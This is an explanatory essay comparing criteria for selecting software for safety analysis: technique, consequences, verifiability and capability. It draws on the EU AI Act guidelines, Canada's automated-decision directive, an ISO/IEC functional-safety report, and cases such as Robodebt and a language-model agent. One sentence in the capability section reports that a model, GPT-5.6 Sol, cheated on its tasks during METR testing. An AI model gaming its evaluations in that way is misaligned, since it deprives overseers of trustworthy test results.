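A learned component doesn't fit this process well, because its only specification is its training examples and engineers mostly have to rely on testing it. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events. On one well-established test of resistance to adversarial attacks, researchers have not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent. On this view, scarce experts should work on the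 systems for which the old methods fail.

The National Academies do not suggest that other software needs no analysis. That would be true only if somebody else were already analysing it, as usually happens with aircraft and boilers. Nobody was doing this for Robodebt, which ran for four years, or for the Boston hospital's alerts, where a reminder about lead tests failed for 850 days.

The rule Robodebt used to calculate welfare debts needs safety analysis, whichever experts do it. A defender of the technique criterion can argue that welfare debts are a matter for lawyers and auditors, and that machine learning specialists have little to add, but this is a good reason to choose different experts, and the rule still has to be analysed. The lawyers who eventually won refunds for Robodebt's victims took up the case after the government had taken the money.

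### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to decide by technique which systems to cover. It applies to a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) can help companies interpret the definition, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

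The Commission applies the definition both to learned systems and to "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", including expert systems, inference engines and search methods. One of its examples is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, so MYCIN would count as AI. A system does not have to keep learning once it is in use to meet the definition.

Other paragraphs are hard to reconcile with this. The Commission excludes a chess program that scores positions with a heuristic and uses minimax, a search which assumes that each player will choose their best move. Its reason is that such programs apply predefined rules and do not learn from data, but the same is true of an expert system. It also refers in passing to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A medical expert system can therefore be a leading example of AI or not AI at all, and the guidelines give no test for telling which.

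The depot's four routing rules could count as AI or not depending on how they are implemented, even though the vans would take the same routes either way. If an inference engine applies the rules, the depot has an expert system, which the Commission lists as AI. If a programmer writes them as ordinary if-statements, the program looks like what the Commission calls basic data processing, which follows "fixed human-programmed rules".

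Some learned programs may also fall outside the definition. The Commission excludes certain models that speed up an established optimisation method, for instance by supplying learned heuristics. A route planner guided by a neural network might therefore be excluded, even though a bad network can make its routes slower.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticises the first version of the guidelines, and the wording it objects to is still in the July 2025 text. One criticism concerns logistic regression, a long-established method that fits a weight to each of several facts about a person and turns the weighted total into a probability. The guidelines mention it among the exclusions, but the council argues that it is still covered when an authority uses it to decide who receives public assistance.

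The council also finds a contradiction with recital 12, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission accepts that some optimisation models can infer, yet classes them as basic data processing. It treats many years of use as one sign that a system belongs in that class. It also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The council calls this reasoning strange.

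According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, the exclusion of logistic regression could free many insurers and lenders from the Act's strictest duties. Its lawyers and the council read the same paragraph in opposite ways, which supports the complaint that it is unclear. The lawyers suggest that one reason to favour older methods may be that people understand their risks better. But the Australian government misjudged what would happen when it used averaging, one of the oldest methods.

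Robodebt would probably fall outside the European definition of an AI system. The AI Act treats decisions about eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but only if an AI system is involved. Dividing a sum by 26 is a fixed rule, and the Commission's examples of excluded software include a program that calculates a population average from a survey. Victims would still have some protection, because European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions whatever technique they use.

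The uncertainty probably matters little for most companies, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Data Protection Report advises companies to start with what a tool is for, and to check the definition only if that use would be high-risk or subject to transparency duties.

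### Systems that decide something serious

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions apply according to what a system is used for. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. Administrative decisions are those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the technique can be anything from fixed rules to neural networks. The directive also covers systems that only help an official, for example by summarising a file or estimating the probability of fraud.

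The argument for choosing systems by their effect on people is that a person who receives a false demand for A\$5,525 is equally badly off whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced it. The usual objection is that nearly every program affects somebody, so analysts would spend their time on trivial ones.

Canada requires more work for systems that could do more harm. Departments assign each system to one of four levels based on the effects of its decisions, which range from brief and reversible to irreversible. Under the rules that applied until June 2025, a system at the lowest level needed no outside review and could make decisions without human involvement. At the two highest levels, a person had to make the final decision. The top level also required at least two expert reviewers and the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. According to the Government of Canada's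 *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

The guide also exempts systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. This is sensible where the law contains the rule, because the legislature has already made the judgement. But a department that is mistaken about the law could wrongly exempt its own system. Robodebt's managers might have claimed that their program only calculated overpayments, even though it replaced human investigation of mismatched records and the law did not provide for its averaging of income.

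Canada also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, which would have addressed Robodebt's legal fault. But this safeguard depends on honest officials, and The New Daily reports that the royal commission found Australian officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme. Canada also exempts some bodies, including its tax agency, and systems that predate April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

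A harder problem for the consequence criterion is that people may not know the consequences beforehand. A hospital may install a reminder system as a convenience, and its doctors may come to rely on it over the years. Canadian departments have to update their assessments when a system's function or scope changes, but in the hospital example only the doctors' habits have changed. Safety analysis therefore has to cover how people use a system as well as what its designers intended.

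### Systems that existing methods cannot verify

Engineers who follow the verifiability criterion ask how much evidence they can get. The main example of this approach is a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It gives guidance, not requirements, on the electronic systems that keep machinery safe.

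The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, and no known methods sufficiently reduce the risk of Class III technology. A single system can contain technology from several classes. In a neural network, the arithmetic library can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple model whose parameters an engineer chose by hand can be Class I, because existing procedures cover the engineer's reasoning.

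The report also distinguishes how engineers use the technology:

| Use of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inside the safety system while it runs | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| B: only during development | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| C: outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
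| D: isolated, with no effect on the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Engineers can therefore use even a Class III network if they isolate it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how hydrogen will spread in an enclosed space and shows the prediction to operators. A separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown, so the designers put the AI at level D. That level is reasonable for the shutdown, but if a reassuring prediction makes operators wait longer before acting, the AI has some influence on safety, and level C might be more accurate.

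The verifiability criterion is useful because it directs effort to where evidence is missing. A system's class can also change as methods improve, so a Class III network can move to Class II.

Robodebt's averaging rule was easy to verify, so a safety analysis that covered only unverifiable systems would have excluded it. The ISO/IEC report does not limit analysis in this way, since Class I technology still has to meet the existing standards, which begin with an analysis of what could go wrong. The classes apply to systems that already matter, and they help engineers choose a method.

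### Capable and general models

Recent laws on advanced AI select systems by capability or a proxy for it. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. SB 53, a California law of 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at $10^{26}$. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also concentrates on general-purpose AI. The AI Act's chapter, SB 53 and the report do not deal with rule bases or a drone's collision-avoidance network.

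The argument for this criterion is that engineers normally need to know what a system is for and where it will operate before they can analyse its hazards. The developer of a language-model agent, which can run code, send messages or make payments, does not know this. Customers may use the same weights to answer patients' questions, order supplies and test software, and a fault in the weights can affect all of these uses.

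Capable models can also make testing less reliable, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks. A rule base gives the same answer in testing and in use if its inputs are the same. The theorem on power-seeking adds little to this argument because it is about optimal planners, which trained models rarely are.

Critics object that computing power is a crude measure. Two models trained with $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations may be almost equally capable, but only the second is above California's threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. And an agent's danger depends heavily on its permissions, which the number of operations does not measure.

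Lawmakers can argue that a threshold is easy to apply, that developers can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross it, and that it only has to pick out a few companies for closer attention. These are fair reasons to use a threshold as a first filter, provided that lawmakers keep adjusting it as training methods change.

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS would have met a capability threshold. This is not a flaw in laws written to prevent catastrophes, but a government would leave a serious gap if it assumed that only the frontier models on its list need analysis.

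### Six cases

The criteria lead to different conclusions about six programs of the kinds described so far. The control network is small, like those for drones, and its proof covers a limited range of speeds. The last column gives each program's likely position under the Commission's guidelines.

| Program | Learned? | Serious consequences? | Do existing methods fall short? | Highly capable or general? | AI under the EU guidelines? |
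|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-averaging rule | No | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Diagnostic rule adviser | No | Yes | Only in part, if it uses certainty factors | No | Unclear |
| Route planner | No | Depends on what the vans carry | No | No | Unclear |
| Minimax chess program | No | No | No | Capable at chess only | No |
| Small verified control network | Yes | Yes | Outside the proved range | No | Probably |
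| Language-model agent | Yes | Depends on its permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the consequence criterion clearly selects the benefit rule for safety analysis. The diagnostic adviser depends on that criterion almost as much, even though a wrong prescription can kill. An organisation that drops the criterion needs another way of identifying such programs.

Safety analysis should consider a system's capability and generality separately. A chess program may beat every human player, but it can only choose chess moves, so it doesn't need weeks of safety analysis.

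The technique criterion covers the control network but not the benefit rule, although in this comparison the network has much better evidence behind it. Within the proved range, engineers know more about the network's behaviour than the Australian government knew about its own averages. The capability criterion leaves out the network, although a network failure could cause a collision.

The weakness of the consequence criterion is that a system's rating can vary with its use, which is why two entries begin with "depends". A planner that routes parcels needs less attention than one that routes ambulances, even if the code is identical. An agent that drafts letters for a clerk to sign is less dangerous than one that can make payments. Someone has to examine each use, and the people who deploy the system are best placed to do it.

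The developer of a general-purpose model releases it before most of its uses exist, so nobody can list them all and assess their consequences. Capability is a reasonable substitute, because it gives the best available estimate of how bad the worst uses could be. Consequence suits a deployer better, because the deployer is judging a particular use.

### How to analyse them

A system's consequences or capability determine whether it needs safety analysis. The technique it uses and how far it can be verified are poor guides to that decision, but they are good guides to the method of analysis, which depends on where the system's serious faults are likely to be.

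A proof about the benefit rule's code would be nearly worthless. The analysis consists of comparing the rule with real cases and asking a lawyer whether the statute allows it. A checker can find conflicts and gaps in the diagnostic adviser's rules in an afternoon, but specialists then have to try cases at the edge of its field and monitor how often each rule fires. A certificate can show whether the route planner's route is optimal, but people still have to examine the map and the objective.

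The control network needs a closed-loop proof, a reliable way to detect when the aircraft has left the range the proof covers, and a safe fallback for when it does.

For larger learned systems, the National Academies describe an approach in which engineers list scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway, and set an accuracy target for each instead of one average for everything. The target can be stricter where a mistake would do more harm. A separate team collects the test data, so that cases the developers overlooked are not automatically missing from the test too. The National Academies acknowledge that some assumptions cannot be checked before the system is in use, especially the assumption that the unfamiliar inputs it encounters will resemble those in the test.

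When testing cannot give enough confidence, engineers can change the design. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three arrangements from a draft of the ISO/IEC report. The first is a conventional back-up, and the second is a supervisor that restricts the AI to a set of safe actions. If neither is possible, engineers can run several learned components and combine their outputs by voting. Egawa and Mariani recommend that different teams build these components with different training data, labelling rules and sensors, so that they are less likely to share a weakness.

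A language-model agent needs the most items from this list, as well as payment limits and a person's approval for anything irreversible. If the depot later gives the agent access to customers' bank details, the depot has to repeat the analysis, even though the model has not changed.

A spreadsheet that decides which customers must pay in advance needs much less safety analysis. Someone can check it against last year's orders by counting how many of the customers it marked as risky had always paid on time.
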